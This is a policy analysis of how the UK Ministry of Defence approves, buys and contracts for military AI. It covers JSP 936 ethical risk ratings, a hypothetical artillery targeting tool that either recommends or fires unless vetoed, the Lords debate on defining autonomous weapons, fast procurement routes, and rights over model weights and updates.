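The Second Permanent Secretary is one of the MOD's most senior civil servants. A project too small to need senior approval on financial grounds can still reach that level, because the ethical rating applies to it too. For risks rated major or above, the MOD should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

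The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains when a system's safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose a team thinks a version of the artillery tool that can fire would pose a severe risk without safeguards. The team adds a veto button, a boundary on the map and an automatic stop if the radio link fails, and now rates the risk as major. The decision then moves from the Second Permanent Secretary to a committee.

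Less scrutiny makes sense for a system with strong safeguards, but only if those safeguards work. If the officer is usually too busy to use her veto, the team has counted a safeguard that barely exists, and the system may get approval at a lower level as a result. Senior leaders must review the risks with expert advice, which may catch the mistake. JSP 936 also recommends an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for projects with significant ethical risk, but does not require either.

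AI used for kinetic effects (broadly, physical force) and AI in novel or contentious applications need "special attention". The rule for referring such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit is unclear. It could cover all of them, or only those whose risk is high enough to need top-level ownership. Under either reading, weapons have no minimum risk rating, so an AI weapon with a moderate residual risk could in theory be approved within the Army.

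*Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025), the MOD's account of how the system is working, does not rule this out. MOD organisations manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level", and applications that are inherently novel, higher risk or contentious "may" need approval from very senior people, including ministers.

Each major MOD organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures it has the right processes for assurance and for escalating serious risks. The RAISO does not test or certify individual systems and does not appear in the approval table.

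### The artillery tool goes through twice

Suppose the Army first wants the artillery tool to make recommendations, and later wants it to fire unless someone vetoes the mission within sixty seconds. The questions in the table below come from JSP 936. The answers are inferences about an imaginary tool, and the answers in the last two rows are the least certain.

| Question | Tool recommends | Tool fires unless vetoed |
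|---|---|---|
| Whom could it affect? | The officer, the gun crews, enemy soldiers and people in the village | The same people |
| What does the software do? | Finds and ranks vehicles, proposes guns and rounds | All of that, and orders the guns to fire |
| Where is a person involved? | The officer picks the target and gives the order | A commander switches the mode on, and the officer can cancel each mission |
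| What happens if her screen loses its link? | The guns stay silent | The guns fire, unless the designers made the tool stop |
| Is this AI in kinetic effects? | Arguably | Yes |
| How great is the residual risk? | Lower | Higher, unless other safeguards compensate |

The team should assess how much the recommender's advice influences the officer. JSP 936 also recommends that an expert check the output further when AI supports important or risky decisions. In a busy brigade headquarters, that expert might well be the same officer. Even though the recommender cannot fire weapons, the team should give it a high risk rating too if she has no second source and no time to check its advice.

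In the veto version, the team has to explain who is accountable if the tool destroys an ambulance while the officer is on the radio. The team could name the officer, but she may have had no real chance to intervene. It could also name the commander who switched on the mode, or whoever accepted that sixty seconds was long enough for a veto. JSP 936 requires the team to say who is accountable but doesn't specify who it should be, and it sets no minimum time for a veto.

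The broken link also needs an explicit decision. The MOD requires teams to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" when it leaves the conditions it was built for, particularly because of enemy action. For the artillery tool, failing safe would mean holding fire, while failing operational would mean carrying on even if an enemy jammed the link to stop the officer from using her veto. The Army might still prefer the tool to fail operational if failing safe would let the enemy silence its guns by jamming the link.

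A wrong strike would do about the same harm in both versions, but it is probably more likely in the second, because inattention could cause one without anyone ordering it. That should raise the rating, perhaps from major to severe, and send the decision to the Second Permanent Secretary. A team could try to lower the rating by allowing the tool to fire only at howitzers within a small area. The MOD already requires limits on a system's behaviour, which can restrict where it operates, when it operates or what it does.

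Turning the recommender into the veto version would almost certainly require a new assessment, even if it took only a software update. A new assessment might not be required if the officer started passing every recommendation to the guns without looking, because the software, its permissions and its official context of use would all stay the same. JSP 936 requires people to monitor the AI's performance and manage risks throughout its life, so someone might notice that she had stopped checking, but not by measuring only how often the tool labels a howitzer correctly.

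### Judging how a system works, not what it does

The MOD has no list of acceptable and unacceptable AI systems. It argues in the cover note to JSP 936 that it could not write one, because whether a system complies with policy "is determined by how it does it", not by what it does. The MOD accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make an idea acceptable by changing the system or the arrangements around it.

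The 2022 policy compares AI to electricity. Engineers planning a large new system deal with electrical safety during design and manufacture, rather than starting by asking whether using electricity will make the system unsafe. The MOD wants to treat AI in a similar way, because limits set at the start could be arbitrary and soon out of date.

There is a good argument for judging each system in its setting, which could avoid the mistakes of a fixed list. A list that banned firing without human approval would forbid the automatic mode of a warship's close-in gun, which may be all that can save the crew from a missile. If the list instead allowed all decision support, it would permit a targeting tool whose users have no time to check its output.

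The comparison with electricity is less convincing, and the MOD concedes important differences. Electricity powers a gun but does not help choose its target. If the concern is which decisions people hand over, what the system does matters a great deal.

The approach also sets no fixed limit on how much can be delegated. The MOD requires meaningful human control, but the people who decide what that means in a given case mostly work for the organisation that wants the system. In a war, they would be under great pressure to accept less control. A fixed rule would sometimes be wrong, but it would be harder to set aside under that pressure, and outsiders could check whether the MOD had followed it.

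The government has made at least one commitment that does not vary with context. It promises that people will keep political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. The Lords committee wanted to go further, with an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The MOD could make a similar commitment for conventional weapons without banning any, for example by requiring a minister to approve every system that can fire without a person's approval.

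### Exceptions and the duty to stop

JSP 936 contains many compulsory requirements and several ways to postpone or adjust them. In the cover note, the Ministry of Defence called the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance", but the note sets no deadline.

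The directive also allows "tailoring" where a particular kind of AI makes it impossible to meet some requirement. The team must then assess and manage the extra risk. Older AI already in use has to comply only as far as possible, and tailoring covers the rest. The MOD also accepts that it may have to trade off ethical risks against military needs. The RAISO must then make sure that someone identifies and manages the risks of the trade-off.

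Some flexibility is reasonable for a new set of rules, and the MOD did not want to seriously hinder research while people learned to apply them. However, because teams can tailor the requirements, a statement that a system complies with JSP 936 does not show whether the team met every requirement as written or tailored several of them.

The rules on stopping are firmer. The MOD must safely halt the development or use of a system if it is causing severe harm, significant harm is imminent, or there is a catastrophic risk. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable limits, the MOD must take it out of use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". The MOD must not adopt AI where the problems of assuring it create too much risk.

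These are real constraints, but they depend on someone noticing the problem and having the authority to act. JSP 936 does not specify who gives the order to halt, or explain how a brigade in battle would replace a tool it had come to rely on. If the artillery tool started to mistake lorries for howitzers, the officer might be the first to notice, so the Army would need to tell her beforehand whether she could switch the tool off herself.

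In October 2025, eleven months after the directive became public, the MOD described its use of responsible AI as being at "a formative stage". *Laying the Groundwork* reports that MOD organisations had appointed RAISOs and that over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest problem was a shortage of qualified people. The MOD judged that governance matched the amount of AI in use. It did not publish how many systems had received each risk rating, or whether anyone had refused or halted one, which would be better evidence of how the procedure works than the number of officials appointed.

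### The Lords ask for a definition

A House of Lords committee spent a year examining AI in weapons and published its report, "Proceed with Caution", in December 2023. The government called its approach ambitious, safe and responsible, but the committee wrote in its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), that "aspiration has not lived up to reality".

Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) describes the committee's members as coming entirely from the core of the British political and security establishment, and the committee's conclusions as "hardly radical".

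One of its main criticisms was that Britain had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon, and it proposed two. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or attacking a target.

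These definitions are broader than the MOD's idea of an autonomous system. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* contrasts the British approach, which required a machine to understand higher-level intent, with American and Red Cross definitions based on whether the machine selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Under the Lords' definition, even the automated version of the artillery tool, which follows a fixed rule, would be fully autonomous.

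The government refused to adopt either definition. It argued that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already prohibits the behaviour that worried the committee. It also feared that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, which would hold Britain back while less scrupulous countries carried on.

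Its third argument concerned the committee's definition of full autonomy, which depends on what a weapon can do, even if its owners never let it. An artillery tool that the Army had locked in recommend mode would still count as fully autonomous if the software could fire by itself. A ban based on the definition could therefore cover a weapon that never acts autonomously.

That is a sound objection to using the definition as a ban, but the government acknowledged that the committee had not proposed this. A country can also define a class of weapons to count them or to send them for stricter approval. Computer Weekly quoted the MOD as saying that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, but without a definition, nobody outside the MOD can tell which weapons this rules out.

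Lord Browne made a similar complaint when the Lords debated the report in April 2024. He said that even a provisional definition would have shown what the government was thinking, and that without one the committee had to make "a series of inferential leaps" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). He understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which he called only a small step forward because it did not explain words such as "goals" and "unpredictable".

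The committee and the government were closer on human control. The committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially in selecting and attacking targets, and the government said it was already committed to this. Both agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines and that operators need proper training. The committee thought this training should give operators the confidence to override a system.

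The committee had also discussed setting a minimum level of human involvement. It recognised that this would be hard because the right level depends on how complex the weapon is, how well its operators understand it, and where and for how long they use it. It still thought the MOD should do the work. The government's response described the many stages at which people are involved but did not set a minimum. JSP 936, published later that year, left the question to each project.

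In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness called Britain something of an international outlier on definitions. The witness thought that "context-appropriate human involvement" was promising, however, and could win support abroad if someone worked out what it meant. One way to do that would be to set a minimum level of human involvement, which might be as simple as a rule that no officer may be responsible for vetoing two fire missions at once.

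### The review and the unpublished guidance

The MOD undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years. The public version dates from November 2024, which made a review due by November 2026. The directive is a few months older than the public version. Officials told the department's ethics advisers in May 2024 that they had recently issued it internally, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024).

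No revised version appears to be public. The MOD may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, or it may be working on a replacement. In their June 2026 letter, the department's leaders promised to "develop MOD's legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", but they gave no date for this and did not mention JSP 936.

Only Part 1 of the directive is public. Part 2, which the MOD had planned to develop during 2024, explains how to carry out an ethical risk assessment. It now exists, but *Supporting Resources*, an undated page on the training site made with Dstl, describes it as "not currently available to the general public". Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions five starter questions in an appendix to Part 2, and a separate library of ethical concerns from earlier projects, with the solutions that teams adopted. The library may not be public either.

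The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for people who develop AI under JSP 936. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook as following a system through its life. The approval table in Part 1 of JSP 936 shows that the Second Permanent Secretary must approve a severe risk, but Part 1 does not explain what makes a risk severe instead of major. A company working on an artillery tool can ask its contact at the MOD or Dstl for access to Part 2, but people who live near the guns' targets, or who want to know why a British weapon hit the wrong vehicle, can read only Part 1.

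## How AI is bought: routes, speed and money

JSP 936 covers how the MOD decides whether to use an AI system, but other rules govern how it buys one. A contract can settle what the software will do before the project team has finished assessing what it should do. Since 2024 the MOD has also been trying to sign these contracts much faster.

### A cycle for ships and aircraft

The traditional route is a cycle called CADMID, after its stages: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. For an armoured vehicle, staff work out what the Army needs, compare the options and settle the requirements. A company then proves its design and builds the vehicles, and the Army uses them for decades before scrapping them. Most of the big decisions come before manufacture begins, because later changes are so expensive.

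The MOD still runs software and AI through this cycle, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the Washington think tank CSIS. The imaginary artillery tool from earlier sections would fit the cycle badly. Manufacture would take almost no time or money, because software only has to be copied. Most of the work would come in the in-service stage, which the cycle sets aside for maintenance. Servicing a howitzer returns it to its original condition, but retraining the tool on new drone footage changes how it behaves. An update could add the sixty-second veto clock years after officials had approved a tool that only made recommendations.

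*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the same problem in other countries. Traditional procurement relies on requirements staying fixed, while AI developers train, test and retrain their systems. It also relies on acceptance tests, which work well for a missile that does the same thing every time under the same conditions but only partly show how a machine-learning system might fail.

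Defence procurement can also be slow. The American F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told British MPs that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the same inquiry that in defence buying, lawyers argue for years before "a big bit of plant" arrives, while software companies get something working, test it with users and keep improving it. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) largely accepted this criticism.

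The MOD had already tried to respond. Its Integrated Procurement Model of February 2024 limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. It also made "spiral" development the default, in which the MOD gets a basic version into use quickly and improves it from experience.

The committee welcomed the spiral approach but found little mention of pace in JSP 936, the MOD's document on using AI safely. Goussac and Boulanin found that the Integrated Procurement Model, which is about buying quickly, does not explicitly address how the MOD will meet its commitments on responsible AI when it buys. Neither document gave a project team much help in buying quickly while also using AI safely.

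### The case for speed

Ministers argue that slow buying is itself dangerous. When the UK government announced its drone spending in June 2026, it pointed to the wars in Iran and Ukraine, where innovation cycles are "measured in weeks, not years". Goussac and Boulanin report that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy finds countermeasures. If the Army took six years to buy a tool for recognising howitzers, the enemy might have stopped using those howitzers by the time the tool arrived.

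Small companies also argue that slow contracting makes it harder to raise money. *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* (Coulter, 2026) quotes Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean, as saying that "capital follows contracts". When the MOD takes months or years to negotiate, a start-up has no revenue to show investors, and Beddis called reliance on free trials "completely unsustainable". Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group said that promising companies would run out of money or look elsewhere. Hadean itself has sold to the American military.

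Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told a House of Commons Defence Committee inquiry that fewer than one in five start-ups in the British AI sector last four years or more. Other witnesses described the MOD as "very difficult" to work with. It also tends to specify technical details too early, which stops companies from proposing better solutions.

Founders and investors gain from faster contracts, but that does not make them wrong to want them. Faster buying could also make AI safer if soldiers got a corrected version of a faulty tool in weeks instead of years. The risk is that the MOD saves time by cutting checks rather than delays, so it matters which parts of the process each new route removes.

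### The three-month lane

In April 2026 the MOD introduced a segmented model, which uses different routes for different kinds of purchase. Software, AI and off-the-shelf products follow a three-month route. CSIS contrasts this with the previous average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million.

On paper that is 26 times faster, but the two figures cover different kinds of purchase. The old average covers large contracts, presumably including ships and aircraft, while the lane takes products that may be much cheaper and may already exist. The brief does not report how long the lane's first contracts took. The three months also cover only the time to a contract, and soldiers may wait much longer for a tool they can use.

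If the Army bought the artillery tool this way, the ethical risk assessment could run alongside the negotiations. Three months is still a short time to finish it, especially if the risk is severe enough to go to the Second Permanent Secretary. The team could sign the contract first and finish the assessment before anyone used the tool. But if the assessment then showed that the tool needed a different kind of veto, the MOD would have to pay for a change or accept the original.

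CSIS proposes that each round of work in the lane should produce safety evidence in proportion to the system's JSP 936 risk rating. To move to the next phase, the company would need good enough evidence, not just a deliverable. This would slow risky projects more than harmless ones. The lane is currently open to AI as a type of product, and CSIS notes that the MOD still has no separate acquisition pathway for it.

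### Twenty-six suppliers and one ceiling

The main route for buying ASGARD software is the Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence framework (DDAD), a list of approved suppliers from which the MOD places individual contracts. DDAD is an open framework, which means the MOD can reopen the list periodically and companies that missed the first competition can apply before the framework expires.

The Ministry of Defence's *DDAI/010 Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* shows that the MOD published its first notice about the framework in May 2025. The MOD invited companies to apply on 19 August and approved a list of suppliers on 9 January 2026, about eight weeks later than planned. The process took less than eight months, but none of the approved companies had yet won any work.

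The framework concentrates on the "Decide" part of sense, decide and effect. In the tender notice, the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025), it has five categories, or lots:

- Data Integration: connecting, checking and cataloguing data as it arrives.
- Accelerators: AI models, automated workflows and the tools to build and run them.
- Applications: building and updating the programs that people use.
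- Edge Storage and Compute: computers that keep working near the front line when connections are poor.
- Services: training, advice and trial projects.

The artillery tool could draw on all five lots, though its target-ranking model would probably come under Accelerators. The Army would publish a problem, such as finding howitzers in drone video faster, and suppliers in that lot would submit proposals. The MOD would score these on quality and price, with some credit for social value (wider public benefits), and give the work to the highest scorer. It would agree the pricing at that point, because the framework sets no single pricing model.

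The Ministry of Defence (2026) named 26 successful companies in its award notice. It marked 11 of them as small or medium-sized: Antillion, Applied Data Science Partners, Faculty, Hadean, Intellium AI, Jet Engineering System Solutions, Mind Foundry, Oxford Dynamics, Plextek, Rowden and SensusQ. The other 15 are Anduril, Atos, BT, CACI, Cognizant, Deloitte, Helsing, Leonardo, Oracle, QinetiQ, Research Innovations, Roke Manor Research, Systematic, Tekever and Telicent. The MOD's summary in the same notice gives a different figure, 14 British small and medium-sized firms. Six companies won places in two lots, the maximum. The notice does not show which companies are in which lots, so outsiders cannot tell from it which ones may compete to supply the AI models.

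Anduril and Helsing supplied parts of the ASGARD prototype in Estonia, and the framework gives them a way to keep working on the project. It also lets small companies compete without going through the full qualification process each time.

The MOD valued the whole framework at £180 million, or £216 million with VAT, and the total was the same in the first version of the tender notice. Allison, writing in UK Defence Journal, reported a plan worth up to £900 million, and CSIS later repeated that number. The higher figure comes from adding up the five lots, each of which the MOD listed at £180 million. But the MOD noted beside each lot that its value "may be shared with other lots", so all five draw on the same £180 million, and one lot could in theory use up most of it.

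Even the lower figure is a ceiling, and the MOD has not promised to spend it. The award notice lists each company's contract at £1, or £26 in total. These values are evidently placeholders, since actual spending depends on the later competitions. If the MOD reached the ceiling over four years, it would spend an average of £45 million a year.

The dates in the two notices don't match either. In the tender notice, the framework runs for four years from November 2025, and two possible one-year extensions would take it to November 2031. The award notice also describes an initial period of four years, but its dates, 26 January 2026 to 26 January 2029, cover only three. Since the MOD wrote "four" in both notices, the 2029 date is probably a mistake. The ceiling in the award notice applies only to the initial period, so it is unclear how much more the MOD could spend if it extended the framework.

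In August 2025 the MOD wanted "decision-support and decision-making software", the phrase that worried Drone Wars UK, but in January 2026 it described the framework's purpose as "decision-supporting capabilities". The MOD may have narrowed what it wants to buy, or the later description may just be shorter. The MOD also allowed for purchases unrelated to ASGARD and had earlier considered letting allied countries use the framework, so its eventual scope could be wider than the "Decide" label suggests.

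### Taskforce RAID and its exemptions

The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID) has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" as well as a faster timetable, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The announcement does not list the controls or specify who can withdraw the exemptions.

The government promises that RAID will work within "strict policies and assurance processes", and it planned a new AI Expert Advisory Group whose members would have technical and ethical expertise. So the exemptions do not appear to cover JSP 936. But the two sets of controls may be hard to separate. If RAID's projects no longer went to the Investment Approvals Committee for financial approval, someone would have to make sure that any major ethical risk still reached it or another suitable body.

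RAID chooses its work by urgency and military value. Its first projects, in intelligence and planning, appear to be decision support, but it also runs the drone-swarm competition, which allows much more delegation to AI. RAID therefore handles some of the MOD's least and most delegated uses of AI, and the government has not said whether its special exemptions apply to both.

Bloxham called RAID "a credible attempt to move at the speed of software", but added that it relies on a system never designed for that pace. RAID might buy a planning tool in weeks, then wait months for a secure network to run it on or for trained people to use it. Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said he was determined that RAID would not be "another piece of window dressing".

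### The Sovereign AI programme

The £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme is unrelated to DDAD, which has a ceiling of the same amount. It makes the government an early customer for British AI start-ups and small firms, in civilian work as well as defence. Companies propose technology that is ready to demonstrate, test it in real conditions and keep the intellectual property, which matters for later contracts.

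The government announced the first two awards on 2 December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Doubleword won £2 million to make it cheaper for government to run AI models on British computers. Arondite won £3.1 million for Sovereign Harness, an addition to its Cobalt software, as part of work led by RAID. The two awards total less than 3 per cent of the programme's budget. The government planned to open the next round on 7 December.

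The Royal Navy, UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt, according to the Cabinet Office. Sovereign Harness will let the armed forces swap Cobalt's AI models without replacing the rest of the system. This would reduce dependence on one supplier and let the forces replace a poor model quickly, but the system could then behave differently from the one they originally bought. If Cobalt were used to suggest which drone should investigate movement on a beach, for example, a new model might make better or worse suggestions while the product's name and controls stayed the same.

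The programme chooses firms that are British, technically promising and ready for a trial. It selected both Arondite, whose software coordinates drones and sensors in military operations, and Doubleword, whose software makes computing cheaper.

### The money in the Defence Investment Plan

On 30 June 2026 the government launched its spending plan for the armed forces, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026). The plan commits £298 billion over the four financial years to 2029/30, and several of its headline figures involve AI.

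| Item in the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Autonomous systems for all three services | Over £5 billion |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion |
| UK Defence Innovation | £1.6 billion |
| Drones and ASGARD for the Army | £1.6 billion of new investment |
| Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER | £200 million of new investment |

These amounts overlap, so they do not add up to a total for AI. The Army's £1.6 billion, for example, is part of the £5 billion for autonomous systems and pays for drones as well as software. UK Defence Innovation also supports quantum technology and other work. The MOD does not divide the £200 million between RAID and FRONTIER in its summary.

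The plan's figure for the Digital Targeting Web is £1.8 billion, while techUK's analysis put the addition for the web at £740 million. The figures could both be right if £740 million is new money and the rest was already in the budget, but the plan's summary does not give a breakdown.

Even if RAID got all £200 million, that would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the £298 billion defence budget. But a planning tool might cost less than one armoured vehicle and influence where a commander sends hundreds of them, so a financial threshold is a poor guide to which purchases need the closest attention.

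The plan's new affordability check is also in tension with RAID's exemption from standard financial controls, which the government had announced three weeks earlier. The MOD blames past problems on a habit of starting projects it could not afford, and the government says it inherited 49 major projects, of which 47 were late or over budget. The MOD says it will now start work on a new capability only when the Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, judges it affordable and deliverable. An exemption for small, quick projects may be sensible, especially if the MOD can abandon failures cheaply, but it has not explained where a successful RAID project would rejoin the normal system.

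### Sorting by authority

The new routes differ in how they select purchases, but their published rules have something in common.

| Route | What qualifies a purchase | Does it sort by authority taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month lane | It is software, AI or an off-the-shelf product | No |
| DDAD framework | It fits one of five technical lots | No, though the focus is on decisions |
| Taskforce RAID | It addresses an urgent military problem | No |
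| Sovereign AI programme | It comes from a British start-up or smaller firm and is ready for a trial | No |

DDAD comes closest, because "Decide" is a step in the targeting process. But both the recommending and veto versions of the artillery tool belong at that step. They could also cost the same, come from the same company and go into the same lot.

The first round of scoring for DDAD did not separate them either. Companies earned marks for experience, supply chains, mature products, open design, willingness to collaborate, ability to expand, research and support for the Army's industrial strategy. The second round had technical questions that differed by lot, plus a presentation and checks on finances and social value. The MOD did not include the technical questions in the public notice, and some might have been about human control. A later competition for a particular tool could also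 include such questions. Under the published rules, a higher degree of delegation does not trigger a different buying route.

There are reasonable arguments against having a separate buying route for AI that makes delegated decisions. The risk rating in JSP 936 should already bring more scrutiny to a tool that fires by itself than to one that labels photographs. Buyers can handle price and delivery while the ethical assessment covers what the tool is allowed to decide. Such a route might also encourage companies to describe everything as decision support to avoid it.

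Goussac and Boulanin argue that when a government buys AI, it can turn its general promises about responsible AI into obligations before the system is used. They want officials to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable" before inviting bids, instead of adding safeguards later. For the veto version of the artillery tool, the Army could require the guns not to fire when the officer's screen loses its connection. It could also set a minimum time for her to object and a maximum number of missions she may see at once. The MOD can test those requirements, and they give a company much more detail to design for than "context-appropriate human involvement" does.

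The SIPRI study draws on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, but Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that it is still hard to establish how governments apply their commitments when they buy AI. Their argument therefore rests more on the logic of contracts, which seems sound, than on proof that better buying has prevented harm. They also argue that speed and responsibility need not conflict. If the MOD improves a system in short rounds, a named person has a chance to stop it in each round, provided that person has the authority to do so.

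CSIS proposes a shared classification for defence AI, which would help buyers compare products. Staff already describe individual systems on a standard form, and JSP 936 requires them to define each system's operational design domain, but these descriptions don't give buyers a common vocabulary. The classification would cover technical performance, where a system sits in a workflow, "authority delegation", and how the system affects an organisation's decisions.

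Under the proposal, the Defence AI Centre would lead the work, and the MOD would commission outside researchers to write a first draft. The centre would then publish a basic version and refine it through real purchases. In its brief, CSIS does not define the levels of authority. It wants the classification mainly to help people compare and assure systems, a more modest purpose than choosing a buying route.

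To be useful, the classification would need an entry for each function, because one system often delegates different functions to different degrees. It would also need to record what the software can do separately from what its users are permitted to let it do. A buyer could then see when a tool sold for giving recommendations already contained the code to fire, and could pay for a version without that code.

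### Buyers who know what to ask

A classification works only if someone can check whether companies have put their products in the right category. The Defence Committee found that Britain's defence AI sector lacked skills and that responsibility within the MOD was spread too widely. The head of the Defence AI Centre was a one-star officer, too junior to change how the whole organisation adopted AI. The committee recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI. RAID now reports to him, which partly meets this recommendation.

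The committee wanted buyers to consider how AI might improve any new capability, and early advice on major programmes to cover the same question. That would help the MOD find more uses for AI, without necessarily identifying which decisions the AI would take over. The committee had deliberately left the ethics of AI weapons to the House of Lords.

CSIS interprets the committee's findings as showing that AI experts had little influence on purchasing decisions, and argues that without capable buyers the MOD cannot apply its own safety requirements when it matters. There has been some progress. Commercial X, a team in the National Armaments Director Group that tries out new ways of buying, started a programme for staff who buy experimental technology, and the first recruits joined in March 2025. It also developed a course with the Defence AI Centre called "How to buy AI". Palantir and Faculty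 had both praised the team to the committee, and Palantir found it "less risk-averse". Both companies sell AI, so their praise is better evidence that the team is easy to do business with than that it checks its purchases well.

CSIS considers these efforts too small for the amount of AI the MOD intends to buy. It wants basic training for every procurement officer and deeper training for those handling riskier systems, with certificates they must renew. The basic training matters because companies increasingly put AI inside products they sell as something else. An officer buying a radio or camera may not realise it contains a model that selects what the user sees. CSIS suggests that the MOD borrow specialists from companies and universities for fixed periods while it trains its own people.

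The drawback of borrowing specialists from industry is that they might help to assess a former or future employer's product. But an untrained officer would depend on the company's account of what it was selling. If a supplier offered the artillery tool as "decision support", somebody on the MOD's side would need to know enough to ask what happens when the sixty seconds run out.

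## What contracts must settle: data, updates and supplier limits

An MOD buyer may find out what happens when the artillery tool's sixty seconds run out and still have no right to change it. The supplier may own the model, keep the data, decide when to release updates and set its own limits on how an army can use the tool. The contract has to settle all of this, preferably before a brigade depends on the tool.

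### What the MOD needs to hold

An army that owns a howitzer and its manuals has most of what it needs to repair the gun. An AI tool has more parts, and the supplier can keep several of them after the tool reaches the front.

| Item | In the artillery tool | What is hard to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The labelled drone footage from which the model learned | Find out why it confuses lorries with howitzers, or train a replacement |
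| Model weights | The numbers, set during training, that turn a picture into a label | Run the tool without the supplier |
| Evaluation data | Footage kept back for tests | Check whether a new version is better |
| Configuration | Settings for the veto time, the map limits and the response to a lost link | Rebuild the tool as the MOD approved it |
| Operational data | Footage and corrections from the tool's use in the field | Retrain it for the war the Army is actually fighting |
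| Logs | Records of what the tool proposed, which version was running and what the officer did | Work out what went wrong after a strike |

CSIS argues that everything here except the logs, which it does not list, needs its own contract terms.

Having a copy of a model does not give the MOD permission to use it freely. The MOD might keep the weights on its own server under a licence that forbids anyone to alter them or show them to another company, so it could run the model but not correct it. Permission is also of little use if nobody at the MOD or Dstl knows how to retrain the model.

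The MOD can run a supplier's model, change it and give it to another contractor without owning it, but only if it has negotiated a licence that allows this.

### Where the standard terms stop

MOD contracts use standard conditions called DEFCONs for matters such as intellectual property and technical data. According to CSIS, the MOD built these around patents, designs and technical documents. Existing terms also cover software, but not training data, model weights, evaluation data or configuration.

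This matters because engineers may not be able to correct a model by editing its code. If the Army has the right to see and change the code of an older fire control system, an engineer can find the rule causing trouble and rewrite it. In the artillery tool, the code may only load the weights and pass pictures through them, with no line that defines a lorry. The MOD could have full rights to the "software" and then spend months arguing with the supplier about whether that word includes the weights or the footage.

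A project team can write special terms to fill the gap. But each team then negotiates alone with a company that knows the product much better. CSIS wants the MOD's commercial staff to write standard clauses once and reuse them, with the rights over each item matched to what the mission needs.

JSP 936 sets firmer requirements for suppliers' evidence than for contractual rights. AI from suppliers must inspire the same confidence as AI the Ministry of Defence builds itself. Teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence, document where all training and test data came from, and justify their confidence in any third-party software inside the product. On rights, JSP 936 says only that contracts "should consider" long-term support, including access to data, algorithms and models, and clear ownership of each.

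The directive says only that teams "should" consider paying for access to weights and training data, so a team that considered and decided against it would still have complied. CSIS overstates the directive by calling this a requirement and referring to a "right of access".

Under another MOD rule, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied, before anyone reuses a model, that they have enough information to understand it, including its known errors and weaknesses. This applies to models that a supplier has retrained. But the MOD only recommends the contract terms that would give it this information.

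### When the supplier retrains the model

Suppose the enemy starts hiding howitzers under a new kind of netting, and the artillery tool begins to miss them. Halfway through the contract, the supplier retrains the model on fresh drone footage. The new version finds most of the hidden howitzers, but it also labels some lorries under netting as howitzers.

Where the model runs partly determines whether the Army hears about a model update in time. If it runs on MOD computers, someone at the MOD usually has to install the update. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and sends back the results, it can replace the model overnight, and the officer's screen will look the same. The supplier section of JSP 936 sets no notice period. CSIS wants a minimum notice period before a supplier materially changes or withdraws a service.

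CSIS cites a 2025 European Defence Agency finding that military AI needs updating too often to go through full requalification every time. CSIS proposes a quicker route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data for the same conditions. Material changes, such as a new model architecture, a new operating environment or a different level of risk, would not qualify. The Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, and each programme's technical and assurance authority would decide whether an update met them.

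The netting update is hard to classify because it looks routine, being for the same battlefield, but its mistakes with lorries change the risk. Nobody will know about those mistakes until someone tests the new version. So the supplier's word that an update is routine should not be enough, and even the quick route needs some testing.

JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, and the contract determines who can carry them out. The MOD has to rely on the supplier's scores if only the supplier has suitable footage, but can find the fault itself if it has its own pictures of netted lorries that the supplier has never seen.

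The risk owner may then refuse the update, but this will not help much if the supplier has stopped supporting the old version or has already replaced it on its servers. The MOD needs a contractual right to keep using the old version, with security fixes, for a fixed time, and to return to it if the new one performs badly in the field.

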